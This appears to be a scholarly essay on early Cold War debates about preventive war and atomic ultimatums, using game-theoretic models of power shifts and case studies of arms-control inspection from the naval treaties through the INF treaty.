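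In *The Outlook for Mankind*, an article of April 1948, Russell listed six possible futures and ranked a division of the world into two spheres above even a quick American victory. He thought such a division unlikely because he did not believe that the Soviets were sincere about coexistence. Blitz observes that the world was more or less divided in this way until the Soviet system collapsed. Forty years without a general war show that Russell was too confident that an arms race must lead to one, although they do not prove that the danger was small.

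Blitz defends the threat with an argument from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare held that it can be right to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out, because the threat may do more good than harm even if the act would not. This defence applies to a bluff, but Russell told Freeman that he had been prepared to fight.

The fourth premise, that a threat would bring the Soviets in, required the United States to have the means and the will to carry out the threat, and to be able to tell whether the Soviets had complied. The Soviets also had to believe that complying would spare them.

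### The means

In January 1946 American planners based their plans for a war with the Soviet Union on 196 atomic bombs, when about seven existed. Since the previous autumn, planners had been asking for more bombs than the factories could supply. In *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945), Groves told the Army Air Forces that their draft estimate of the number needed for national security was excessive. He was also having trouble keeping his staff. Many scientists and technicians at Los Alamos were eager to return to civilian life, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information.

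The American stock had grown to around fifty bombs by the middle of 1948. Each one took a team of specialists about two days to assemble, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The Army had sent most of its soldiers home, while Soviet armies were still within reach of western Europe.

Russell told Marseille that professional strategists had raised this objection with him, warning that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviets from reaching the Straits of Dover. The Americans would at first have to drop their bombs on western Europe, he wrote, because Russia would be out of range. The newspaper report *Europe's Fate in New War* describes a lecture in Amsterdam in October 1947 in which he had said that the nations of western Europe must perish as important nations if Russia and America went to war. Two months later, in London, he recommended the threat. In public he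 still predicted a short war, telling his Westminster School audience that one fought before the Soviets had bombs would end fairly swiftly in a Western victory. But if western Europe was lost in the meantime, as he feared in his letter to Marseille, fighting early would have saved much less than he had suggested in 1945.

The United States would have had difficulty bluffing the Soviet Union about its military strength. Few people knew how small the American stock of atomic bombs was, and Truman himself did not learn the figure until April 1947. But Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow information on American production of bomb material, and anyone could read about the demobilisation in the newspapers.

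### The will, and the dispute among historians

In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, Truman refused to transfer custody of atomic bombs to the armed forces. He told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September he assured James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, that he would use the bomb if he had to, though he prayed he never would. Moscow had reason to expect atomic retaliation if it attacked western Europe, but much less reason to expect an American attack over its refusal to sign a treaty.

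Historians disagree about whether military drawbacks or moral objections ruled out preventive war. Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that Americans in the early Cold War thought it morally illegitimate to start such a war, and that this belief constrained their leaders. Marc Trachtenberg, in *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), finds that officials took arguments for preventive war more seriously than Silverstone's account implies, and he gives more weight to calculations of power. His evidence includes Truman's note, which supports his case only weakly.

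Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel showed in *War for Peace* (1990) that interest in preventive war extended well beyond a few generals, which is hard to reconcile with a settled taboo against it. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester asks why the United States showed restraint and considers several explanations, including a shortage of bombs and moral scruples.

NSC-68, an April 1950 review of American strategy, gave both military and moral reasons against attacking first. It estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that a surprise attack "would be repugnant to many Americans", and that even a victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideas. Blitz quotes the moral passage at length, but it comes after the military one.

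While the American monopoly lasted, expected losses and moral objections both weighed against an attack, so Washington's restraint cannot show which mattered more. Bas and Coe's explanation is that Washington expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. A government that thought it had until 1953 did not need to decide in 1947 whether it was able or willing to attack. For an ultimatum, however, it matters whether the obstacle was expected losses or morality. A larger stockpile could have made the threat believable within a few years if the obstacle was expected losses, but if it was moral, Stalin could have discounted the threat however many bombs the Americans built.

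### Knowing whether Moscow had complied

Russell's demand was better designed than Groves's rule in one way, because compliance was easier to check. Outsiders could easily have seen whether the Soviet Union signed a treaty and admitted inspectors, but not whether it had begun work on a bomb.

The ultimatum would have been hard to enforce after the Soviets accepted it. If they had admitted inspectors to their known plants and hidden another, Washington would have had to decide whether to start a war on suspicion. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already concluded that inspection alone could not give security, and in 1949 American analysts doubted their own evidence of a finished plutonium plant. Stalin could therefore have accepted the ultimatum, delayed the inspectors and continued his bomb program in secret. He would have risked war only if the Americans found out and were sure enough to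 act.

### What Moscow could expect in return

Perkins defends Russell against the charge that he demanded the end of the Soviet state. Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up its right to arm and make war, but would have left it free to remain socialist. Soviet leaders had little reason to rely on this. Under the scheme in Russell's article of August 1945, everyone would have disarmed except the United States and its allies, and under Baruch's plan the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Churchill wanted the Soviets out of eastern Germany, and Stimson had briefly hoped in July 1945 to use the American lead to change the Soviet constitution. A Soviet government that gave up its bomb programme under threat would have been less able to resist the next demand.

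A larger American stockpile would have made this problem worse, because it would have made the threat more frightening without making the promise more reliable.

In a 1947 article in Foreign Affairs, the American diplomat George Kennan described another obstacle. He thought the Soviet government could back down, but that threatening gestures might put it "in a position where it cannot afford to yield", even when yielding was sensible. He advised making demands that let Moscow comply without losing too much prestige. A public ultimatum of the sort Russell wanted would have done the opposite. Blitz is generally sympathetic to Russell but considers it a weakness that Russell never debated Kennan's argument.

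### Berlin as a test of the monopoly

The United States never sent the ultimatum, so the Berlin blockade is the closest thing to a test of atomic pressure. In late June 1948 the Soviets, undeterred by the American atomic monopoly, cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of the city, which lay deep inside their zone of Germany. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in July the Americans sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but none of those sent to Britain could carry an atomic bomb.

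The Soviets kept up the blockade for more than ten months. They lifted it in May 1949, after the airlift had brought Berlin through the winter and a Western counter-blockade had hurt eastern Germany. They had harassed the transport planes but had not tried to shoot them down. Fear of the bomb may have contributed to that restraint, but the Soviets had just fought Germany and had other reasons to avoid a war.

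Washington never explicitly threatened to use atomic bombs over Berlin, so the episode shows only how much pressure the monopoly exerted by itself. The Soviets also gave up little by leaving the transport planes alone, whereas Russell wanted them to admit foreigners to their most secret plants and abandon a bomb that they were about a year from testing. Since the monopoly did not make them quickly reopen the roads to Berlin, it probably would not have made them admit foreigners to those plants.

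After the Berlin crisis, Russell wanted the West to use threats to deter Soviet expansion rather than to extract concessions. In his 1951 letter, he called his hope of inducing the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan "vain" and wrote that, after Berlin and the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia, he had wanted the West to tell them that it would tolerate no further aggression.

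## Game theory: when a leading state gains by waiting, bargaining or attacking

Russell wanted the leading state to threaten war while it could still win one with few losses. Political scientists have since studied the same choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their models leave out most of what interests historians, such as Stalin's character and Truman's temper, but they show when a leading state would prefer war to waiting and when its rival would believe a threat.

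### Why states fight when both would prefer a bargain

War destroys things that two governments could have shared, so if both have a fair idea of how a war would end, they could both gain by agreeing on that result beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing explanations for why they fail to do so. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misrepresent. The second is the commitment problem, in which the governments can't reach a bargain they both prefer to war because at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

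Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. To avoid a war while it is weak, it promises not to demand more once it is strong. The neighbour knows that, whatever the promise, it will later have to give in to larger demands. The rising state can offer compensation while it is weak, but if everything it can give is worth less to the neighbour than fighting now, the neighbour attacks. In Fearon's account, the neighbour attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

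Fearon's historical example is 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and it might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans. But nobody could have enforced such a promise, and a stronger Russia could have pushed further without Austria-Hungary daring to resist. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

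Fearon also argued that a rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its own future strength, if that removes the reason to attack it. International control of atomic energy would have been such a limit, because a Soviet Union with no mines or reactors of its own would have had no bomb to exploit later. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving way, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to fight now.

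Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when the amount one side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by keeping the peace. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both governments care enough about the future, preventive war follows when the chance of victory shifts by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points.

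Powell's work also bears on the order of steps in a control plan. States sometimes bargain over sources of strength, such as a mountain pass, so each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result that such bargaining need not end in war as long as small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly. War becomes a danger when one concession changes them abruptly. By the same reasoning, a plan for atomic control would have had a better chance if no single stage shifted the balance of power far. That was hard to arrange in 1946, because one stage would have opened a plant that its host could seize and, by Baruch's estimate, use to make a bomb within a year.

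### A model of a technology that spreads

Bas and Coe adapted this reasoning to a technology that one state has and another is trying to get. State A, the leader, and state B, the rival, divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period, one of them proposes a change to the division, and the other accepts it, refuses it or starts a war. A war ends the bargaining permanently. The winner takes everything, and the war lowers both sides' payoffs in every later period. After each peaceful period, B has some chance of acquiring the technology.

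The model needs six quantities:

- p10 is A's chance of winning a war while only A has the technology.
- p11 is A's chance of winning once both have it.
- cA and cB are the costs of war to A and B in each period, as a share of what they are dividing.
- λ is the chance that B succeeds in any one period.
- δ is the value today of one unit received next period, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient government.
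- k is δ/(1 − δ), the value today of receiving one unit in every period from the next one onwards.

A goes to war if

p10 − cA + kλ(p10 − p11) > 1 + kλ(cA + cB)

The 1 on the right-hand side is the entire disputed stake. To keep the peace, B can at most let A have all of it until B gets the technology, because B can't make a credible promise about what happens afterwards. Once B succeeds, it demands a new division that matches its new strength, and A is left with p11 + cB.

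The formula compares attacking now with waiting one more period. If A waits, it receives the whole stake for that period instead of its return from war, a gain of 1 − (p10 − cA). But B may succeed in the meantime. A would then receive p11 + cB in every later period, instead of the p10 − cA it would have received from war. The present value of that loss is k times the difference between the two amounts. A attacks when this loss, multiplied by λ, is larger than the gain from waiting.

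In one of Bas and Coe's illustrations, δ = 0.9 (so k = 9), p10 = 0.9, p11 = 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1. With these values, war brings A 0.8 per period, so waiting gains it 0.2. If B succeeds, A's share drops to 0.6. That is 0.2 less than war would have brought in every later period, a loss worth 1.8 today. A therefore attacks only if λ is above 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

| Cost of war to each side | A's return from war, per period | A's share once B succeeds | A attacks if λ is above |
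|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | about 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | about 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | A never attacks |

With costs of 0.2, A does as well by living with an armed B as by fighting, so it has no reason to attack even if B is certain to succeed next period. In general, A attacks only if p10 − p11, the drop in its chance of victory, is larger than the sum of the two costs.

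Bas and Coe illustrate the war case with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to the northern Māori tribes, which then raided tribes to the south that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Muskets gave a large advantage (a large shift, in the model's terms) and made attacking easier (low costs), and the northern tribes could expect the traders to reach their neighbours soon (a high λ). The case fits the model, but a tribe that simply wanted land and captives while it had the better weapons would have behaved in much the same way.

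### Threats against a distant rival

Bas and Coe do not discuss ultimatums, but their formula suggests that a threat of war is hard to believe when it is made while the rival is far from success. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and λ is only 0.05. If A demands that B give up its programme and B refuses, A can still do better by keeping the peace than by attacking, and B can work this out too.

The inference needs a qualification, because the threshold of 0.11 assumes that B gives A the whole stake while B develops the technology. If A has only 0.9 of the stake and cannot get more, A gains 0.1 by waiting instead of 0.2, and the threshold falls to about 0.06. A leader with other grievances can therefore credibly threaten war earlier, but its rival can then meet those grievances and keep its laboratories. When λ is 0.05, for example, A will leave B's programme alone if it receives about 0.89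 of the stake. Such a threat suits Churchill's demand that the Soviets leave eastern Germany better than it suits Russell's demand for inspectors.

Bas and Coe see some of this caution in Soviet conduct. In their account, the Soviet Union avoided provoking the United States to the point of war before 1949 and then became bolder, approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Berlin blockade fits that account less well, since Stalin began it a year before he had a bomb.

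### Why the leader waits

B usually gets closer to success as it works, so λ rises over time. Bas and Coe show that A's incentive to attack then grows each period if the shift in power is larger than the costs of war. Early on, A prefers to put off those costs. It attacks only when B's success seems so near that preventing it is worth more than another period of peace.

With the values in the example, suppose λ is 2 per cent in the first period and rises by two points each period. A waits for five periods and attacks at the start of the sixth, when λ reaches 12 per cent. There is a 27 per cent chance that B has succeeded by then. If so, A made no error, because the risk in each of the five periods was small enough to justify waiting.

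Bas and Coe explain American restraint before 1949 by Washington's belief that a Soviet bomb was years away. Historians who attribute the restraint to a shortage of bombs and troops have to explain why the shortage lasted. When Washington decided to rearm, after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, it reached the strength it wanted in about two years. It could have done the same between 1946 and 1948, so the shortage may itself have resulted from that belief. Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show whether the costs of war would have prevented it anyway. Officials would have left similar papers whether they thought war was too costly or thought it could wait.

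This makes an early ultimatum even harder. The leader needs forces to make its threat credible, but it has little reason to buy them while the rival seems years away from the technology. By the time it buys them, the rival has more to give up and a fair chance of finishing before the leader can act.

### Why the rival hides its progress

Bas and Coe compare a leader that observes B's progress perfectly with one that can't observe it at all. The first can wait to attack until B is one step from success, when λ, the probability that B succeeds in a given period, is effectively 1. The second has to guess when B will succeed from its own experience with the technology. The harder the technology, the wider the range of dates the leader must consider, and the lower its estimate of λ for any given period.

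Suppose B will succeed in the tenth period, but A thinks success is equally likely in any of the first twenty. With the values in the example, A would wait until about the twelfth period, so B would succeed before A attacked. If A could see B's progress, it would attack in the tenth period.

B does no better by describing its progress to A than by keeping it secret, because it would claim slow progress whether or not this was true, and A would learn nothing from the claim. A can, however, check B's progress through inspections. In a footnote, Bas and Coe consider what happens if B allows comprehensive ones. If B's progress has been slow, showing this may be the only way to convince A that success is not imminent and so prevent an attack. If its progress has been fast, inspections make an attack more likely, and B should delay or refuse them.

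A rival therefore gains most from inspection when it is further behind than the leader thinks. The Soviet programme, by contrast, was years ahead of American estimates, and Moscow's spies gave it reason to suspect this. Bas and Coe point out that if Washington did not know about the espionage, it would underestimate Soviet progress. If it did know, it would feed the spies false information, which would slow the programme and lead Washington to expect less of it than Moscow did. In either case, Moscow had reason to hide how far its programme had advanced. They also cite Quester for the view that the Soviets delayed their test until they had enough material for further bombs, to avoid being exposed to attack after a first explosion but before they had a usable arsenal.

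Inspection may also reveal more than a programme's progress. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when Japan's leaders rated their army much more highly than Russia did. Proving its strength might have brought them a settlement, but they would have had to explain how they planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Coe and Jane Vaynman later studied when monitoring for arms control creates this kind of danger.

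### What an early offer can gain

Bas and Coe's most important assumption for an offer of control is that arms control is unenforceable. In their model, A and B can bargain over anything except B's effort to get the technology, because neither can monitor the other well enough to stop cheating. Bas and Coe defend this assumption for the 1940s by arguing that the United States had only rudimentary means of watching the Soviet programme. Their model describes what each side can expect without a verified agreement, so it cannot be used to argue that such an agreement would have failed.

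That is still useful, because neither side will accept an agreement that leaves it worse off than having none. In the example, if λ is steady at 0.2 and there is no control, A attacks. A then gets 0.8 per period and B gets zero, so the war destroys 0.2 in every period. An agreement that reliably stopped B's programme would let the two governments share that 0.2. If λ is steady at 0.05, A does not attack, so an agreement would save nothing. A could still buy out the programme, but it would have to pay B as much as the programme was worth.

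*Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Bas and Coe examine when a state will agree to stop pursuing nuclear weapons, and find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Where λ is rising, that conflict may be several periods away, and both sides can gain by avoiding it. Deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the leader believes the programme is nearing success.

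The late deal has to be more generous to the rival, but it is easier to enforce, because the leader would respond to cheating with immediate conflict rather than only the sanctions it would impose for breaking an early deal. A rival that expects a generous offer later will refuse the early one and keep developing the technology.

This makes it hard to offer control early. The leader must either make a first offer nearly as good as the one the rival expects to get by holding out, or convince the rival that no better offer will come. Convincing the rival is difficult because the leader has a commitment problem of its own: it will want to make the better offer once the rival is close to success. Early inspection has a similar weakness. A rival with little to reveal can safely let inspectors in, but a leader that is not about to attack has little need for the reassurance and little reason to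 make concessions for it.

Spaniel (2019) is more hopeful that concessions can stop a weapons programme. In his model, the rival does not build the weapon if the leader's threat of preventive war is credible or if the weapon is expensive enough. Otherwise, the leader immediately offers concessions in proportion to what the programme is worth, and the rival accepts them. The leader has reason to continue the concessions because the rival could resume building if they stopped. Russell relied on the threat of war, while Stimson's offer of September 1945 was closer to the concessions in Spaniel's model. But such a deal lasts only if the leader can tell whether the rival has resumed work, and Stimson had proposed no way of finding out.

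### Before either side has the technology

Bohr wanted talks before the bomb existed. Bas and Coe also model the case where neither state has the technology yet, and find that war can break out even then. In one of their examples, state A starts with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against state B. In each period, B has a 25 per cent chance of getting the technology first, and A has only a 1 per cent chance. If B gets it first, A's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. A therefore attacks at once, although neither state would have attacked if one of them already had the technology.

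Here, A goes to war because it expects power to shift. If one side would attack once the other had fallen behind, the prospect of that later war makes A more likely to attack now, because A can expect less from keeping the peace. Bas and Coe apply this part of their model to the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, relying on the disputed view that Israel feared an attack on its nuclear programme.

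The result depends on both governments knowing what the technology will do. Most new weapons change the balance only a little, so a government that cannot tell what is coming has no strong reason to fight over it. In 1944 very few people could say what an atomic bomb would mean for a war. If the United States had approached Moscow then, probably neither side would have considered attacking the other to stop its research. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligent AI and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war before anyone has built it.

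### Rivals that can choose to stop

In the 2012 model, B never decides whether to pursue the technology but acquires it sooner or later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. A threat may therefore influence whether a government invests.

They find that peace prevails if B's decision to invest is perfectly visible. B knows that A would see the investment and attack before it paid off, so B does not invest and A has no reason to attack. If the investment is hidden, B may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. A knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that B is building a weapon, so it could attack when B has no programme at all. Bas and Coe describe an earlier paper by Debs and Monteiro, from 2010, in which B builds only some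 of the time and A attacks only some of the time, so neither side's behaviour is predictable.

Visibility therefore has opposite effects in the two models. A leader that can see B's programme clearly can deter B without war if B is able to stop, but if B cannot stop, the leader knows exactly when to attack. Which model applies to a real rival depends on whether its government would halt the programme under threat and whether it believes that halting would prevent an attack.

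The Soviet case does not fit Debs and Monteiro's model neatly. Bas and Coe note that Washington knew a Soviet programme existed and was unsure only of its progress. If the threat of preventive war deters a programme that the leading state can see, it should have deterred Stalin, but it did not. The most likely explanation within the model is that he did not believe the United States would attack over the programme.

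Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, combined the two approaches. B now chooses in each period whether to work on the weapon, and A sees both the effort and the progress imperfectly. The programme has an early and an advanced stage, and A learns only in some periods which stage B has reached. Without a deal, A waits until B seems close to getting the weapon.

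B works at every opportunity, even if A would attack on learning that the programme was advanced. Without a deal, A reacts to how close B seems to be, not to whether B is working, so B gains nothing by pausing. A leader that wants its rival to stop must therefore offer something in return, or punish the work itself at an early stage, when the leader has the least reason to carry out the punishment.

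A's suspicion that B's programme is advanced also grows when A learns nothing new. Suppose B has a 20 per cent chance per period of reaching the advanced stage, and from then on a 25 per cent chance per period of completing the weapon. By the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix, A should estimate the chance that the programme is advanced at about 16 per cent after one period without news, 45 per cent after five and 59 per cent after ten. The estimate never passes 75 per cent, because a programme that had long been advanced would probably have produced a weapon by now. This rising suspicion alone may eventually lead A to attack while B is still at the early stage. In Bas and Coe's model, B can also finish before A expects it.

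If inspectors could report reliably that B was still at the early stage, A's estimate would return to zero and A could wait again. This is the best reason for a slow rival to admit inspectors. If they found an advanced programme, however, A would attack. Better intelligence has mixed effects for related reasons. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, notes that improved intelligence, sabotage and better means of attack may discourage one country from building a weapon while encouraging another.

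In all the models, the leading state has reason to start a preventive war only if it would lose more from the weapon's effect on the balance of power than from the war itself. Hidden programmes make both surprises and mistaken attacks more likely. The models differ mainly on whether a rival's government can be induced to stop, and each model's result on that question simply follows from what its author assumed about the rival's choices.

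### Quantities nobody can measure

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. In the example with costs of 0.1, A attacks once λ passes 0.11. That threshold doubles to 0.22 if A's chance of victory against an armed B is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and A never attacks if the chance is 0.7. The threshold is about 0.05 for a more patient government, with δ at 0.95, and 0.25 for a less patient one, with δ at 0.8. No American official in 1947 could have said whether the chance of defeating a Soviet Union with atomic bombs was nearer 0.5 or 0.7, or whether the cost of trying was a tenth or a fifth of what was at stake.

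λ is the only one of these quantities that governments regularly tried to estimate, and the Americans got the Soviet date wrong by about four years. The others are partly matters of judgement. The cost of a war includes the moral cost of killing civilians, on which Truman and Groves would have put very different figures, and δ depends on how much a president cares about what happens after he leaves office.

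The formula leaves out some costs. Bas and Coe count the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed enough to prevent a war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about having to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower feared that the expense "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and thought the United States might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could. A leader who expects decades of such spending has more reason to attack than the formula allows. Powell also shows that a government may fight a war that is bad for its country if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. These additions make the models more realistic, but each requires another number that neither the leader nor its rival can observe.

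## Comparisons across weapons: when inspection reveals too much

Bas and Coe assumed that neither state could watch the other well enough to enforce an arms agreement. But for most weapons, a government can prove that it is not arming by letting foreign inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman asked why governments so rarely allow this. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016, and rivals that agreed to arm less could often keep the same balance of power for less money.

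Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the transparency-security trade-off. If inspectors learn enough militarily useful information, their government may prefer to attack or build up its own forces rather than keep the agreement. The other state expects this and refuses to admit the inspectors.

### The model, step by step

In the model, state A watches and state B may arm. They bargain over a disputed stake in each period:

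1. A either takes costly action against B, such as attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of the stake.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or refuses the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to spend an amount a on new arms. The effort succeeds with probability λ, and A then learns of it at once.
4. If the effort fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

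Without an agreement, B arms and stays closed. A knows that B is arming, so B has no reason to hide that. It stays closed to protect everything else that foreigners might see.

Under an agreement, B stops arming and A gives it a larger share of the stake. B has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − a

As before, δ is the value today of one unit received next period. S is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and it is the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much more B would have if it were newly armed than if A had caught and punished it. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from one period of cheating, since A withdraws the reward if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, and the right-hand side is B's expected gain. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement.

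Suppose δ = 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10 over all periods. War would give A 7 and B 2, and destroy 1. A newly armed B would have 7, and arming reduces B's payoff by 0.05 per period. If λ is 0.1, A must detect at least 38 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If λ is 0.2, it must detect at least 93 per cent.

The security requirement limits how much inspectors may reveal. Each state must get at least as much from the agreement as it could get by breaking it, and inspection raises what A could get by attacking. With λ at 0.1, A's return from war can rise from 7 to about 7.56 before it becomes impossible to divide the stake in a way that satisfies both states. With λ at 0.2, it can rise only to about 7.06. A technology that the rival could acquire quickly therefore needs closer inspection, but the rival can reveal less before agreement becomes impossible.

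If inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would discover cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so A would lose nothing by trying one.

This result depends on A keeping its own forces. In a second version of Coe and Vaynman's model, both states can arm, and the results are similar. Neither version includes a state that destroys weapons it already has. A leading state that had destroyed its weapons, as the United States would have by the end of the Baruch Plan's stages, would respond to cheating more slowly than if it had never signed.

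### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and eliminate Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

Coe and Vaynman draw on work by Gregory Koblentz to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was helping Saddam's domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam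 and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The recordings are good evidence because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off has less support. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years, so proof that he had disarmed might not have been enough. In the model, each state also knows what the other stands to lose from inspection, but American officials largely did not know this about Iraq and took Saddam's obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

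### The powers between the world wars

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size and total tonnage of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the governments did not think that mattered much.

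The same governments failed to agree on armies and aircraft. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told civilian from military uses, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see "the bareness of the cupboard".

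This supports the idea that governments fear what inspectors will see, but the danger was different from the one in the model. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that France would lose confidence in Britain if it discovered how little the promise was worth. They also feared giving information to an enemy.

### The Cold War superpowers

American officials understood the trade-off early. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that information from inspections might harm a country's security until disarmament was complete.

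Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not let inspectors into American production plants either. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that did not require inspectors. (The appendix gives 1979, the year of its successor.) The negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count silos and submarines.

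Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. But as they mention in a footnote, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. Moscow had reason to refuse the 1964 offer even if verification had been easy, just as it had in 1946.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors. The United States had earlier demanded access to any missile-related site at any time, but lost enthusiasm when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it might let the Soviets inspect a cereal plant. The final terms let each side continuously monitor the gate of one factory and carry out other inspections. American engineers built a scanner that measured part of a missile inside its canister. This was enough to tell the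 banned SS-20 from the similar but still legal SS-25 without revealing more about the SS-25.

The engineers had reduced the trade-off, and Soviet leaders had also changed their view of it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the General Staff, warned in 1986 that foreigners inspecting Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame". The Politburo overruled him because his civilian colleagues had concluded that the military was mainly hiding its own incompetence.

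The theory has difficulty explaining the Soviet change of mind. The factories and divisions were much the same as before, but a new leadership thought that exposing them mattered less. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, those beliefs still need to be explained. Coe and Vaynman also note that their three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may account for only part of that spending.

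### Which technologies are easiest to control

Political scientists have since applied the same reasoning to twenty-four technologies, covering every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They rated each one high or low on two properties.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert civilian equipment to military use. Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other factor is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration depends on the number of uses and the cost of each additional unit, and it affects how much else an inspector would see. Some ratings changed over time, so the twenty-four technologies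 produced twenty-nine cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Verification posed few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States relied on intelligence or tightly limited inspection. |
| Military use hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Where states agreed, they narrowed the ban or accepted close inspection. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites after 1970. States made almost no agreements. |

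The researchers call the last group a "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. The one agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme even though it had joined.

Satellites are a useful test because their rating changed. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification in space. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove otherwise. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

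The rocket case suggests another explanation for SALT I. American analysts could already find the Soviet space-launch sites in 1962, but the Soviets used the same boosters and pads for military missiles. By the early 1970s, they kept the military missiles in silos and launched spacecraft from large, well-known sites. This separation made the missiles easier to recognise even without better satellites, and both changes probably contributed to the agreement.

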